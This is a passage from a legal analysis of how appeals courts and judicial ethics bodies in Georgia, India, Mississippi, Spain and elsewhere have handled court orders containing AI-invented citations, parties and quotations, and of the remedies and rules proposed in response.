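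The appeals judges could decide the immunity question themselves, so they did not need to send it back to the lower court for a better explanation. The invented case was probably not why they reversed the order, since they had stronger grounds, but it was a good reason to check the rest of the order.

### Orders that an appeals court could not review

A year earlier, the same Georgia court had received a ruling that it thought it could not review. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a husband had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only by publication, which Georgia allows if the person suing has made a diligent effort to find the other party. His wife, Nimat Shahid, who had moved to Texas, said he had made no such effort. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, and it refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both in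 an earlier filing and apparently wrote the order too.

Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Lynch did not respond to the accusation, and 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented citations supported a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees.

Lynch also argued that the appeals judges could not review the trial court's findings because Shahid had not provided a transcript of the hearing. That is normally a strong argument, because without a transcript an appeals court presumes that the trial judge followed the law and had evidence for the findings. Watkins held that Shahid had rebutted the presumption by showing that both cited cases were fictitious. The defect was visible in the order itself, and it left the court unable to review her claim meaningfully. The judges vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most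 they could impose. They did not decide whether the husband had searched hard enough or whether the invented cases had changed the result.

Torres also had no transcript, and he lost, although the California judges cited *Shahid* with approval. Shahid's advantage was that her opponent had prepared the order.

The stakes were much higher in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), because Payne is serving life plus 13 years for killing Kenneth Herring after a traffic dispute in 2019. The trial court refused her request for a new trial in September 2025, in an order that assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie had largely written. Nine of the order's citations either named cases that did not exist or misstated what real cases had decided.

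Georgia's Supreme Court justices confronted Leslie about the bad citations in the signed order at oral argument in March 2026. She answered that someone had revised her draft. Law & Crime reported that the draft ran to 37 pages and the signed order to 33, so the trial judge evidently did not sign the draft unchanged, but whoever revised it left bad citations in. Leslie later admitted that she had used AI to draft her briefs and the proposed order without verifying the citations. She identified 12 more bad citations in her trial-court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

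The justices vacated the order because it contained many fictitious or misattributed citations, without asking whether genuine law supported the same result. They told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyer had prepared. They suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and admonished her office, although two justices dissented from the admonishment.

Payne did not get a new trial or a new hearing. According to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026), she had argued that her defence lawyer was ineffective, and the Supreme Court left that claim undecided. The trial court may well reject it again, this time with real citations. A prisoner with a good claim therefore waits longer because of the prosecutor's mistake, though someone other than her opponent then writes the decision.

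### A decision that is "no decision"

The Supreme Court of India took a much stricter view than the Andhra Pradesh High Court. In an interim order of 27 February 2026 in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), it declared that basing a decision on invented judgments is misconduct and not merely an error in decision-making. The two judges told the trial court not to act on the commissioner's report for the time being. They also asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India for their views on the consequences. They had not yet said what should happen to a ruling whose law was otherwise correct.

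The same two judges of the Supreme Court of India answered that question on 2 July in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). The bank wanted to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans, and a tribunal in Mumbai allowed it in August 2024. One of the company's directors appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability elsewhere and that a later letter from the bank had dropped the guarantee. An appellate tribunal rejected these arguments in September 2025. When it described the first tribunal's reasoning, it repeated the six precedents that tribunal had cited.

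The director's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the precedents were fake, and the judges checked each one. Three of the citations did not exist. Two led to real cases but quoted paragraphs that did not exist. The sixth misnamed a real case and also quoted a nonexistent paragraph. The bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

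The invented precedents may well have made no difference to the outcome. The appellate tribunal had a separate reason for its decision, a clause saying that the guarantee would survive a merger, and nobody had denied the debt or the default. Under Tilhari's test, the bank would have had a good chance of keeping its ruling. But the Supreme Court held that a decision resting on even "an iota" of invented precedent, directly or indirectly, is "no decision in the eyes of the law". It set aside both tribunals' rulings without expressing a view on the merits, and asked the first tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. Supreme Court rulings bind every court in India, so judges there can no longer safely apply Tilhari's test.

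The judges did not explain the full legal effect of "no decision". A judgment that is truly void may be open to challenge at any time, even by people who never appealed. Someone who remarried after a divorce could then learn that the divorce never happened, because a stranger had found an invented case in the decree. The judges also said that such a decision must be "set aside at the earliest", which suggests the more workable reading, that it stands until a court cancels it.

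The appellate tribunal's failure is harder to excuse than the Supreme Court's account implies. The judges noted that courts trust the precedents lawyers cite, and that checking every one would be a hardship. But these citations came from a lower tribunal whose work the appellate tribunal was supposed to review. Bonar gave a similar excuse in California, saying she had assumed that citations in the trial court's record had already been vetted. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how invented cases come to seem legitimate by appearing in real legal documents. A court's own ruling is the most convincing of those documents, so a second court may be less suspicious of an invented case than the first was.

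### The remedies compared

| Case | Who introduced the invention | Who raised it | Did it affect the result? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Campos and Munoz*, California | The winning side; the loser's lawyer copied it into the order | The loser's lawyer, late in the appeal | Possibly | Order upheld because of forfeiture |
| *Gummadi Usha Rani*, Andhra Pradesh High Court | The trial judge | The losing side | No, according to the High Court | Order upheld as harmless error; the Supreme Court later froze its effect |
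| *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, Georgia | The winning side's lawyer, in the order | The appeals judges, in their opinion | Unclear, as the order had other serious errors | Order overturned on the law |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia | Apparently the winning side's lawyer | The losing side | Not decided | Order vacated, new hearing |
| *Payne v. State*, Georgia | The prosecutor | The justices | Not decided | Order vacated, new order by the court itself |
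| *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, India | The first tribunal | The losing side, at the second appeal | Irrelevant under the court's rule | Both rulings set aside automatically |

The severity of the remedy depended little on how much the losing party had at stake. The strictest rule came from a dispute over corporate debt, while a woman serving a life sentence received a rewritten order. At least in California, it seems to have mattered more who put the invented case into the ruling. The federal Fifth Circuit sent a Mississippi case to a different judge, but none of these courts did so.

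### The argument for automatic reversal

In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026), James Mixon, the managing attorney of a California appeals court, argued for automatic reversal of rulings that rest on invented cases. His title refers to a rule that lets an appeals court uphold a correct result that a judge reached for the wrong reasons, as a drunken coachman may still get the carriage home. Mixon says the rule should not save such rulings, because they give the appeals court no reliable reasoning to review.

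He is right about some rulings. To review a discretionary decision, an appeals court needs the judge's real reasons. If *Twigg* persuaded the commissioner to give more weight to Munoz's peace of mind, the appeals judges could not determine through legal research how the commissioner would have ruled without it.

His argument is weaker for pure questions of law. The Georgia judges in *Grant* did not need the trial court's order to work out whether the school district was immune, and a remand for better citations would have wasted time. Tilhari could likewise find the Indian law on commissioners' reports himself.

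A stricter reviewer could reply that an invented case casts doubt on the whole ruling. Unlike a misreading of a genuine precedent, it shows that nobody responsible for the text looked the case up, and if nobody checked the citations, perhaps nobody checked the facts either. The many other mistakes in *Grant* support that suspicion. But the suspicion is a reason to examine the rest of the ruling more closely, and the rest might turn out to be fine.

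The other main argument for automatic reversal is deterrence. If the winning side's lawyer supplied the invented case, reversal takes away the benefit. Lynch's client lost his win, which probably matters more to a lawyer's business than a $2,500 fine. Reversal is a weaker deterrent when the judge supplied the invented case. The bank in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* had done nothing wrong, yet it had to start its case again 22 months after winning, while the tribunal merely got the same file back. When the court was careless, reversal punishes a party that could not have prevented the mistake, and it would be better to discipline those responsible.

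### The argument for asking whether it mattered

How much work harmless-error review saves depends on what a second proceeding would involve. Suppose appeals courts find invented cases in 100 rulings, 90 of which would have come out the same with genuine law. Automatic reversal sends back all 100, so all ten wronged parties get a new decision. If harmless-error review identifies seven of the ten and sends back only those, automatic reversal helps three more parties but requires 93 more proceedings, or 31 for each additional party helped.

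If each proceeding requires a judge to spend a day rewriting an order, a total of 31 days seems tolerable, particularly if the ruling keeps someone in prison. If each requires a ten-day trial, the total is 310 days in court, and witnesses must testify again about events they remember less well. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a strict rule is much easier to justify in *Payne* than in a murder trial where the judge cited one nonexistent precedent when admitting a photograph.

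Automatic reversal can also give lawyers a reason not to report an invented case. A lawyer who spots one in the other side's proposed order could tell the judge, who would remove it, but might do better to say nothing and appeal if the client loses. Forfeiture exists largely to prevent this. The Indian judgment makes no exception for a party who knew the case was invented or even planted it, and courts will probably need to create one.

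The limits of this category are also unclear. India's Supreme Court included genuine cases with invented paragraphs, and the Georgia justices also included genuine cases that did not support the point. Lawyers and judges misdescribed precedents long before chatbots, and two careful readers can disagree about what a case stands for. If every such mistake voided a ruling, losing parties could search any judgment's footnotes for a reason to have the case reheard. A rule limited to cases and quotations that do not exist would be much easier to apply. It should not require proof that AI invented them, because the source may be unknown. *Twigg* reached the court from a blogger's article, and nobody established who or what had made it up.

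The cases suggest that the remedy should depend on what the lower court would have to redo. An appeals court can answer pure questions of law itself. If the invented case supported a finding or an exercise of discretion that the judge can reconsider on the existing record, the appeals court should vacate the order without speculating about how the invented case affected it, and have the judge write a new one. A party who introduced the invented case or knowingly kept quiet about it should not be able to raise the objection.

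If a new decision would require a full retrial, some inquiry into harm seems justified, but the winning side should have to prove that the error did none. American criminal law already does this for many constitutional errors. Under *Chapman v. California* (1967), prosecutors must show beyond reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. This is far more protective than Tilhari's approach or the Chubut high court's requirement of actual harm, because doubt about the error's effect counts in the defendant's favour.

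Even this rule would often change the text of an order but not its outcome. A judge who must rewrite an order has an obvious incentive to find genuine cases that support the original conclusion. The losing party benefits from getting reasons that an appeals court can test, but the judge may not truly reconsider the case.

### Checking before the judge signs

Preventing these errors is easier than correcting them on appeal. In July 2026 a trial judge in Atlanta issued a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026), which covers briefs and proposed orders and also applies to people without lawyers. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, and several in these cases ignored it, so requiring another signature may not change much on its own, but it does make it harder for signers to claim later that somebody else was responsible.

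Certification by the parties would not have stopped the invented citations in *Gummadi Usha Rani* or *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, which came from the judge and the tribunal. In California, the appeals judges who decided *Campos and Munoz* amended their opinion a week later to point out the opposite gap, that the state's AI standard for judges seems to cover only material that judges or their staff generate with AI. They added that judges who use no AI must still verify the citations in lawyers' proposed orders. Courts need to check citations from both sources, and the simplest way is to have someone in chambers look up every one just before the judge signs.

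### What the caught cases leave out

When *Shahid* came out, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025) noted that there had likely been hundreds of American filings with invented citations, but that this was the first time its author had seen a court find one in a judge's order. Judges may have missed more of them than this suggests, because an invented case in an order becomes visible only if someone checks it and a court then writes about it. The ones in *Shahid* could easily have stayed hidden, because the appellant needed the court's permission to appeal. The California court had dismissed Torres's appeal before his lawyer noticed anything.

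These cases therefore cannot show how many rulings contain fabricated authority, or how many of those are wrong. They also overrepresent people with lawyers. Above the Law's *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* raises the concern that self-represented litigants may not know enough to challenge a fake case when a busy judge signs the other side's draft. They may never appeal, or may appeal without looking up the citations. The justices in *Payne* raised the problem themselves, but they can do that only in cases that reach them.

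Deterrence is just as hard to measure. The trial court signed the order in *Payne* less than three months after *Shahid*, in the same state, which suggests that vacating the order in *Shahid* did not deter every lawyer in Georgia. But if a lawyer read *Shahid* and checked a draft more carefully, that would not show up in the appeal reports. Comparing Georgia with California would not help either, because losing parties have more reason to look for invented cases in a state whose courts vacate such orders. That state could appear to have a worse problem only because more people were checking.

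All six cases also involved invented law, the AI error that appeals courts are best equipped to correct, so they provide little evidence of how well appeals deal with a faulty summary or a misleading risk score.

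## The appeal over Mississippi's diversity law

In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that contained invented facts and an invented case. The order blocked parts of a state law on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in public education, so it affected teachers and students across the state, most of whom were not part of the lawsuit. The state's lawyers objected within two days. Another 15 months passed before an appeals court canceled the longer-lasting order that followed and sent the case to a different judge.

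### House Bill 1193 and the lawsuit

Mississippi's legislature passed House Bill 1193 in April 2025. The law bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training, favouring anyone by race or sex in hiring or contracting, or running offices or courses that promote certain listed concepts (Arrington, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, 2026). An institution that breaks the law twice, and does not correct the first violation within 30 days, loses state funds until it complies. The law also forbids discussion in schools of listed "divisive concepts" on subjects such as race, religion, national origin and gender identity (ABC News, *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*, 2026).

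A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued state officials in June 2025 in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process. A law can violate due process if it is so vague that people can't tell what it forbids. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Mississippi Center for Justice's *MCJ Heads to Federal Appeals Court to Defend Free Speech* (2026) that parts of the law contradict each other and that teachers and students often don't know what they may talk about.

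The state replied that public employees have no First Amendment rights when they act in a professional capacity. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), which concerned a prosecutor's memo, but left open whether the same rule applies to teaching and scholarship. Because that question was open, the plaintiffs had a serious case, regardless of how the judge handled it.

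### What the first order contained

Judge Henry Wingate, whom Ronald Reagan appointed in 1985, granted a temporary restraining order on 20 July, an emergency order that normally lasts two weeks, until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the appeals judges later found that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in the roles it gave them. They also found that it stated, without evidence, that three universities or colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, and that it cited sworn written declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

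Some of the false plaintiffs were real organisations, such as the Mississippi Library Association. The order also quoted four phrases that are not in the act: "race or sex stereotyping", "race or sex scapegoating", "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". President Trump had used the first two in a 2020 executive order on diversity training, and several state legislatures later borrowed its language. A language model describing an anti-DEI law could easily generate such phrases, just as it generates plausible case names.

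The Magnolia Tribune reported that July that both sides had noticed errors in the order, and on 22 July the state asked Wingate to clarify it. Without explanation, he removed the order from the docket and substituted a corrected version that carried the original date of 20 July. The state asked him to restore the first version as a superseded order so that the public could see what he had changed. He refused and called the errors "clerical". By 4 August he had also ruled that he did not have to explain them, according to Law360's *Jackson Federation of Teachers, et al v. Lynn Fitch, et al*.

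The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case attributed to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025.

### The judge's explanation

That October, after an inquiry from the US Senate, Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", and that chambers had put an early draft on the docket by mistake before its standard review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had introduced a new review plan. He was one of two federal judges who acknowledged that month that AI-assisted drafts had skipped review.

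Posting the wrong file is arguably a clerical mistake, so "clerical" may have described part of what happened, but the parties still had no explanation of why that file contained witnesses who might not exist. The October explanation also does not account for the corrected order, which was presumably the version Wingate meant to publish. That order still contained the *Cousins* citation, so nobody can have checked all its citations either.

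### The injunction and the appeal

On 18 August 2025, after a hearing, Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which can last until a trial. He held that the challenged provisions violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments, according to the Mississippi Center for Justice's *Federal Court Extends Order Blocking Mississippi’s Anti-DEI Law, House Bill 1193* (2025). He left other parts of the act in force, including the ban on preferential treatment based on race, sex, colour or national origin, the Mississippi Free Press reported.

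On 16 September the state appealed the whole injunction to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas (Pittari, 2025, *Mississippi appeals injunction over enforcement of anti-DEI law to Fifth Circuit*). It could not normally have appealed earlier, because federal appeals courts rarely hear appeals against temporary restraining orders. Supporters of the plaintiffs were still submitting briefs six months later, including one from the National Center for Youth Law (2026) on 20 March.

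On 21 August 2026 the appeals court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether another judge should take over the case, News From The States reported. At the hearing on 31 August, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That question puts the burden on whoever defends the ruling, much as *Chapman v. California* does for constitutional errors in criminal trials.

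On 22 October the three judges vacated the injunction and directed the district's chief judge to assign the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion, which Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined. Smith called the trial court's proceedings "a botch job, to say the least".

### Which errors mattered

The opinion criticises several kinds of error, and they do not all support the same part of the result.

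| Error | Where it occurred | Source | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented parties, declarations, quotations and cancelled programmes | First restraining order | The clerk's use of Perplexity, by Wingate's account | Reassignment |
| The nonexistent *Cousins* case | Still in the corrected restraining order | Probably AI | Reassignment |
| Backdating the new order and keeping the old one from the public | Wingate's handling of the state's complaints | The judge's own decisions | Reassignment |
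| Misreading Supreme Court precedent | The legal basis for blocking the law | No established link to AI | Vacating the injunction |

To get a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs must show, among other things, that they will probably win and that they would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The invented quotations from the act could affect a judge's view of the first question, and the false report that colleges had already cancelled programmes could affect the second. But the reported fabrications were all in the July order and its replacement, and Wingate held another hearing before he granted the injunction. The fabrications therefore justify examining the injunction closely, but they are weak evidence that it was wrong.

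The legal errors are a much better reason to vacate the injunction. A judge has no discretion to block a statute based on a misunderstanding of the law. If the majority read the precedents correctly, the court would probably have vacated the injunction even if the clerk had never used Perplexity. And if Wingate had openly corrected his July mistakes and applied the law properly in August, the court might well have upheld it.

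Smith blurs this distinction in one passage of his opinion, where he wrote that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Wingate's admission concerned an early draft of the July order and does not show that AI wrote the legal analysis in the injunction. The invented text does not show a policy agenda either, since a careless clerk with a chatbot could produce the same phrases without any view on DEI.

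### Why the case went to another judge

The appeals judges called reassignment an extraordinary power that they rarely use. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for it, described in *In re DaimlerChrysler* (2002). Under the stricter test, the court asks whether the first judge would find it hard to put aside views that the appeals court has rejected, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the duplicated work would outweigh that benefit. Under the other, it asks whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel found both tests met.

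Wingate's conduct after the state complained is probably the strongest ground for changing judges. The invented witness shows that nobody checked the draft, but his refusal to let the public see the draft or tell the parties how the witness got there gives the parties a reason to doubt how he will treat them next time. There was also fairly little to lose by changing judges, because the case had not reached trial.

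Reassignment also addresses a weakness in the remedy Hannah Payne received in Georgia, where the order went back to the court that had issued it. A new judge has no earlier ruling to defend, but must learn the case from the beginning. But reassignment applies only to this lawsuit, and the panel did not sanction Wingate.

### What the panel left open

The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the act and what law to apply, which may settle much of the case in practice. According to ABC News, the appeals court said the law does not cover scholarly activities, student activities and groups, or creative work. It also said the plaintiffs were wrong to fear a ban on discussing Martin Luther King, the Ku Klux Klan, Juneteenth or *Of Mice and Men*.

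That reading helps teachers in the classroom, but it may weaken their case, because the less the law forbids, the harder it is to argue that it suppresses protected speech. McKenna Raney, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, welcomed the assurance about those topics but said it was still "murky" which discussions the law permits. The assurance also may not hold, because Mississippi's courts have the final say on what the state's laws mean and could read this one more broadly.

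Judge Catharina Haynes wrote a three-sentence concurrence agreeing only with the opinion's last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and sends the case back to a new judge. She added that the new judge should make sure teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. All three judges therefore supported the remedy, but only two endorsed the reasoning, the instructions and the attack on Wingate. Two votes are enough to make the opinion binding on the new judge.

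### Who caught what, and how long it took

The state's lawyers were the fastest check. They were defending the statute, so they were well placed to spot phrases that weren't in it, and they knew whom they represented. More importantly, they attached a copy of the first order to a later motion after Wingate removed it from public view. Smith wrote that the court was "grateful" and "lucky" to have it. Without that exhibit, the appeals judges might have seen only the corrected version and the state's description of the original.

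An appeals court could easily have missed these errors in a smaller case. A party without a lawyer might not keep a copy of a withdrawn order or know to file it as an exhibit.

Mississippi Today caught the *Cousins* citation in the first few weeks, but a newspaper cannot make a judge correct an order. The citation was still in the order when the appeals judges heard the case 13 months later. The parties could not get Wingate to explain himself, and they learned about Perplexity only because a senator asked. Public attention brought out information that the ordinary procedure had not, but an eviction order is unlikely to get that attention.

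The appeal took 401 days, from 16 September 2025 to 22 October 2026. It corrected what the panel saw as legal errors in the injunction and led to a change of judge. It could do little about the restraining order that contained the fabrications, because the injunction had replaced that order more than a year before.

The injunction remained in force during that time, covering essentially the whole 2025–26 school year. Teachers could discuss the forbidden subjects without facing punishment under the blocked provisions, and the state could not enforce those parts of a law its elected legislature had passed. If the law is constitutional, a mistaken ruling kept Mississippi from enforcing the blocked provisions for more than a year. If it is unconstitutional, the injunction protected people's rights despite its faulty reasoning, and they may now lose that protection before any court properly decides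 the question. The plaintiffs did not cause the fabrications, but they will bear much of the burden of starting again.

As of late October 2026, the plaintiffs could still ask the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. Arrington wrote that the state could already enforce the law again, but Raney told the Associated Press that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for a petition passed or the court denied one. Raney's account fits the federal rules, under which an appeals ruling normally takes effect only when the court sends its mandate to the trial court. The rules ordinarily allow 14 days for a petition in a case that does not involve the federal government. Without a petition or an extension, the injunction would have ended around 12 November. The plaintiffs can ask the new judge for another injunction, but that judge will have to follow the panel's reading of the law.

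## Judicial ethics codes and discipline

The Fifth Circuit gave the Mississippi case to another judge, but it did not decide whether Judge Wingate had breached his professional duties. A disciplinary body decides that by applying a code of judicial conduct. It can act even if the ruling was correct or nobody appealed, but it cannot change the ruling. Most codes were written before chatbots existed, but their general duties cover much of what a judge might do with one.

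### A judge asks a chatbot about a witness

An international group of senior judges completed the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct in 2002, and the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed them in 2006. The principles require judges to decide on their own assessment of the facts, free of any "extraneous influences". The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct is more detailed. Neither text binds judges directly, but most American states have adopted a version of the Model Code, and their disciplinary bodies enforce that version. Federal judges have their own similar code.

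Suppose a judge is hearing an assault case without a jury. A neighbour testifies that she saw the defendant throw the first punch. That evening the judge pastes her testimony into a public chatbot and asks whether she is credible. The chatbot answers that she probably isn't, because she gave two different times for the fight.

Rule 2.5 of the Model Code requires competence, which a comment defines as the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the job reasonably requires. *Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers* (2026), by the staff of the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct, extends this duty to understanding what an AI tool can do and where it fails. It quotes a warning from Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel that a tool tends to produce arguments for whatever conclusion the prompt implies. For example, a judge who asks why a witness is unreliable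 will probably get reasons to disbelieve her. A competent judge would know this and discount the answer, but Rule 2.5 alone probably doesn't forbid the question.

Rule 2.7 requires judges to "hear and decide" the cases assigned to them, mainly to stop them from stepping aside without good reason. Ohio's staff argue that it also obliges a judge to decide personally, because otherwise the judge has not really heard the litigant. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises more directly that AI "cannot and should not replace" a judge's discernment about credibility, because that would undermine public confidence in the courts. But a judge who already doubted a witness could call a chatbot's answer a second opinion, much as Judge Padilla in Colombia said he had made up his mind before consulting ChatGPT.

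Rule 2.9, which is harder to avoid, bars a judge from considering communications about a case outside the parties' presence, with a few exceptions. A judge may consult court staff, as long as the judge still decides personally and tries to avoid hearing facts from outside the record. A judge may also get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, after giving the parties notice and a chance to object. Neither exception covers asking a chatbot about the neighbour's credibility, because a chatbot is not court staff and credibility is not a question of law. The better argument seems to be that the rule applies to the chatbot's assessment, although the drafters were thinking of people. The rule lets the parties respond to whatever might sway the judge, and they cannot respond to an assessment they never see. The judge could reply that a chatbot is only a tool, like a dictionary, and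 that using it is not communication, but a dictionary offers no opinion on whether the neighbour is lying.

The same rule forbids judges to investigate the facts on their own. If the chatbot searched the web and found an old fraud conviction, the judge would know something about the neighbour that neither side had presented or tested. Ohio's staff treat this like an ordinary internet search and warn that the judge might have to leave the case, because personal knowledge of disputed facts disqualifies a judge. Their guide's description of AI tools as limited to their training data is out of date. Many chatbots now search the web without being asked, so a judge could break this rule by accident.

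Two other rules fit the example less well. Rule 2.4 bars outside interests and relationships from influencing a judge, and Ohio's staff suggest that AI output might count as such an interest. That reading is strained, because the company behind the chatbot rarely has a stake in the outcome of an assault trial. The broader wording of the Bangalore Principles covers the situation better. Rule 2.12, on supervision, would apply if a law clerk had asked the question and put the answer in a memo. It requires judges to hold their staff to the same duties, so an investigator would ask what instructions the clerk had received and whether the judge checked the work.

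These duties apply whether or not the chatbot was right. If the neighbour was lying and the judge correctly acquitted the defendant, the judge may still have violated Rule 2.9. An appeals court would have nothing to correct, and prosecutors in the United States generally cannot appeal an acquittal anyway.

A violation does not necessarily lead to punishment. Under the Model Code, disciplinary bodies should consider how serious the violation was, whether it was part of a pattern and what effect it had. Good-faith errors of fact or law do not violate the duty of fairness, according to a comment to Rule 2.2. A judge who asked an AI system one question and reported it would probably receive a warning at most.

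### Rules written for AI

Early AI guidance for judges mostly applied these general duties to the new technology. In its 2023 opinion JI-155, Michigan's state bar advised that judges must stay competent with advancing technology, including AI. Arizona added a comment on technological competence to its judicial code, effective January 2026. Comments in the Model Code explain the rules without creating new duties. A comment like Arizona's therefore makes it easier to argue that a judge who used AI carelessly was incompetent, but it does not specify what judges should check. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, has also published nonbinding guidelines for AI in courts.

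Spain has gone furthest in turning such principles into enforceable rules. *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), in force since 30 January, applies to all Spanish judges. It comes from the Consejo General del Poder Judicial (General Council of the Judiciary), which governs and disciplines them. The instruction differs from the Pennsylvania and Ohio documents on several practical questions.

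| | Spain | Pennsylvania | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding; a breach can lead to discipline | The state Supreme Court's interim policy binds judges; the ethics board's guidance is advisory | Advisory |
| Drafting rulings | Allowed with official tools | AI may assist with preliminary drafting | Judges should avoid AI for first drafts |
| Disclosure to the parties | No express duty | No duty yet, but the board advises tracking use | No express duty for judges |
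| Case data | Never in unofficial tools | The policy limits what users may enter | Nothing confidential or sensitive in public tools |
| Verification | The judge must personally review the whole draft | A person must check all output | Judges and staff should check every citation, quotation and legal proposition |

Ethics guidance can affect discipline even when it isn't binding. In Pennsylvania, a disciplinary body may consider a judge's compliance with the board's general guidance, and must give substantial weight to compliance with an advisory opinion the board issued on request. Judges therefore have a reason to request an opinion before using a new tool. The board also considers compliance with the Supreme Court's policy an ethical duty, so a judge who used a forbidden tool could face a complaint even if its output was entirely accurate.

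The guidance differs most on drafting. Quebec's courts adopted guidelines in 2026 that bar the use of AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence and drafting reasons. Ohio's staff allow AI for summarising briefs, proofreading and checking whether the parties have misstated the law, but advise judges to write the first draft themselves. They cite criticism of a tool, being tested in the Los Angeles courts, that drafts tentative rulings in a judge's style. One commentator feared that such a draft could predispose a judge who had not yet analysed the case.

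Spain's instruction allows a judge to use an official tool to draft a judgment, provided that the judge requested the draft, can change all of it and reviews it completely and critically. Judges may use other tools only to prepare or study, and only with openly available sources. A judge may therefore use ChatGPT to summarise a published article, but not a witness statement.

That distinction makes sense for confidentiality, but it does little to ensure that judges think for themselves, because a judge can accept a draft too readily whoever supplied the software. In Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano's *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), Andrés Montalbán Losada, an administrative judge in Murcia who uses these tools daily, writes that the serious danger is a judge who still signs the ruling but gradually stops being its intellectual author. By then the tool has selected the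 sources and ranked the arguments. The instruction forbids judges to include AI text without full personal review. It also provides that an AI-generated draft never counts as an automated decision, which is hard to accept when a judge has signed the draft unread.

The council audits the tools that governments give to judges, which should remove some bad ones. But if the official-tools rule limits trial and appeal judges to a short list, it also makes both courts more likely to rely on the same model and miss the same errors. Spain could reduce that risk by approving different tools for the two levels or by requiring appeal judges to check the sources themselves, but the instruction requires neither.

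Spain's instruction does not require judges to tell the parties about their use of AI. Colombian judges must disclose it. Portugal's judicial council has recommended that judges declare AI use in the ruling, according to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026). Spain does require official tools to keep operations traceable, so investigators may be able to reconstruct what a judge did, but a losing party who doesn't suspect anything will not ask them to.

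Confidentiality rules also rest on differing assumptions about the technology. Ohio's staff warn that a chatbot might learn from a judge's draft order and reproduce its reasoning for one of the parties, who could then write a better brief. This is possible if the service trains on users' prompts, but the chance that it would reproduce the reasoning of a particular draft seems small. A more ordinary risk is that sealed medical records end up on a company's servers without permission. Courts can reduce this risk through contracts and technical controls, which an individual judge using a free chatbot does not have.

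These authorities agree most on verification. Ohio's staff advise judges to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check its work. The comparison may be too generous, because a clerk who has misread a case can usually explain the mistake and learn from the correction, while a chatbot may back up one invented citation with another, as Bonar's false *Twigg* citations show. Ohio's staff also recommend verifying summaries, but rereading the testimony takes much longer than checking citations, and a judge who reads every page of a transcript to check its summary loses much of the benefit of using one.

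New York's courts also require employees to complete a training course before using AI tools and restrict them to tools on an approved list, the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports. Spain's instruction says only that judges may receive training. A mandatory course might improve how judges check AI output, and it would certainly make ignorance a poor excuse. The trial judge in Andhra Pradesh explained her invented citations by saying she had used an AI tool for the first time, but a New York judge who followed the rules would have taken the course before first using one.

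### Spain's 1,000-euro fine

Spain's judicial council punished a judge for using ChatGPT in 2026, under a rule that does not mention AI. The judge sat on a provincial court, where several judges decide a case together and one of them drafts the ruling. He uploaded the case file to ChatGPT and presented the resulting draft to his colleagues as his own legal analysis, according to The Portugal Post. He had forgotten to delete his questions and the chatbot's answers from the text.

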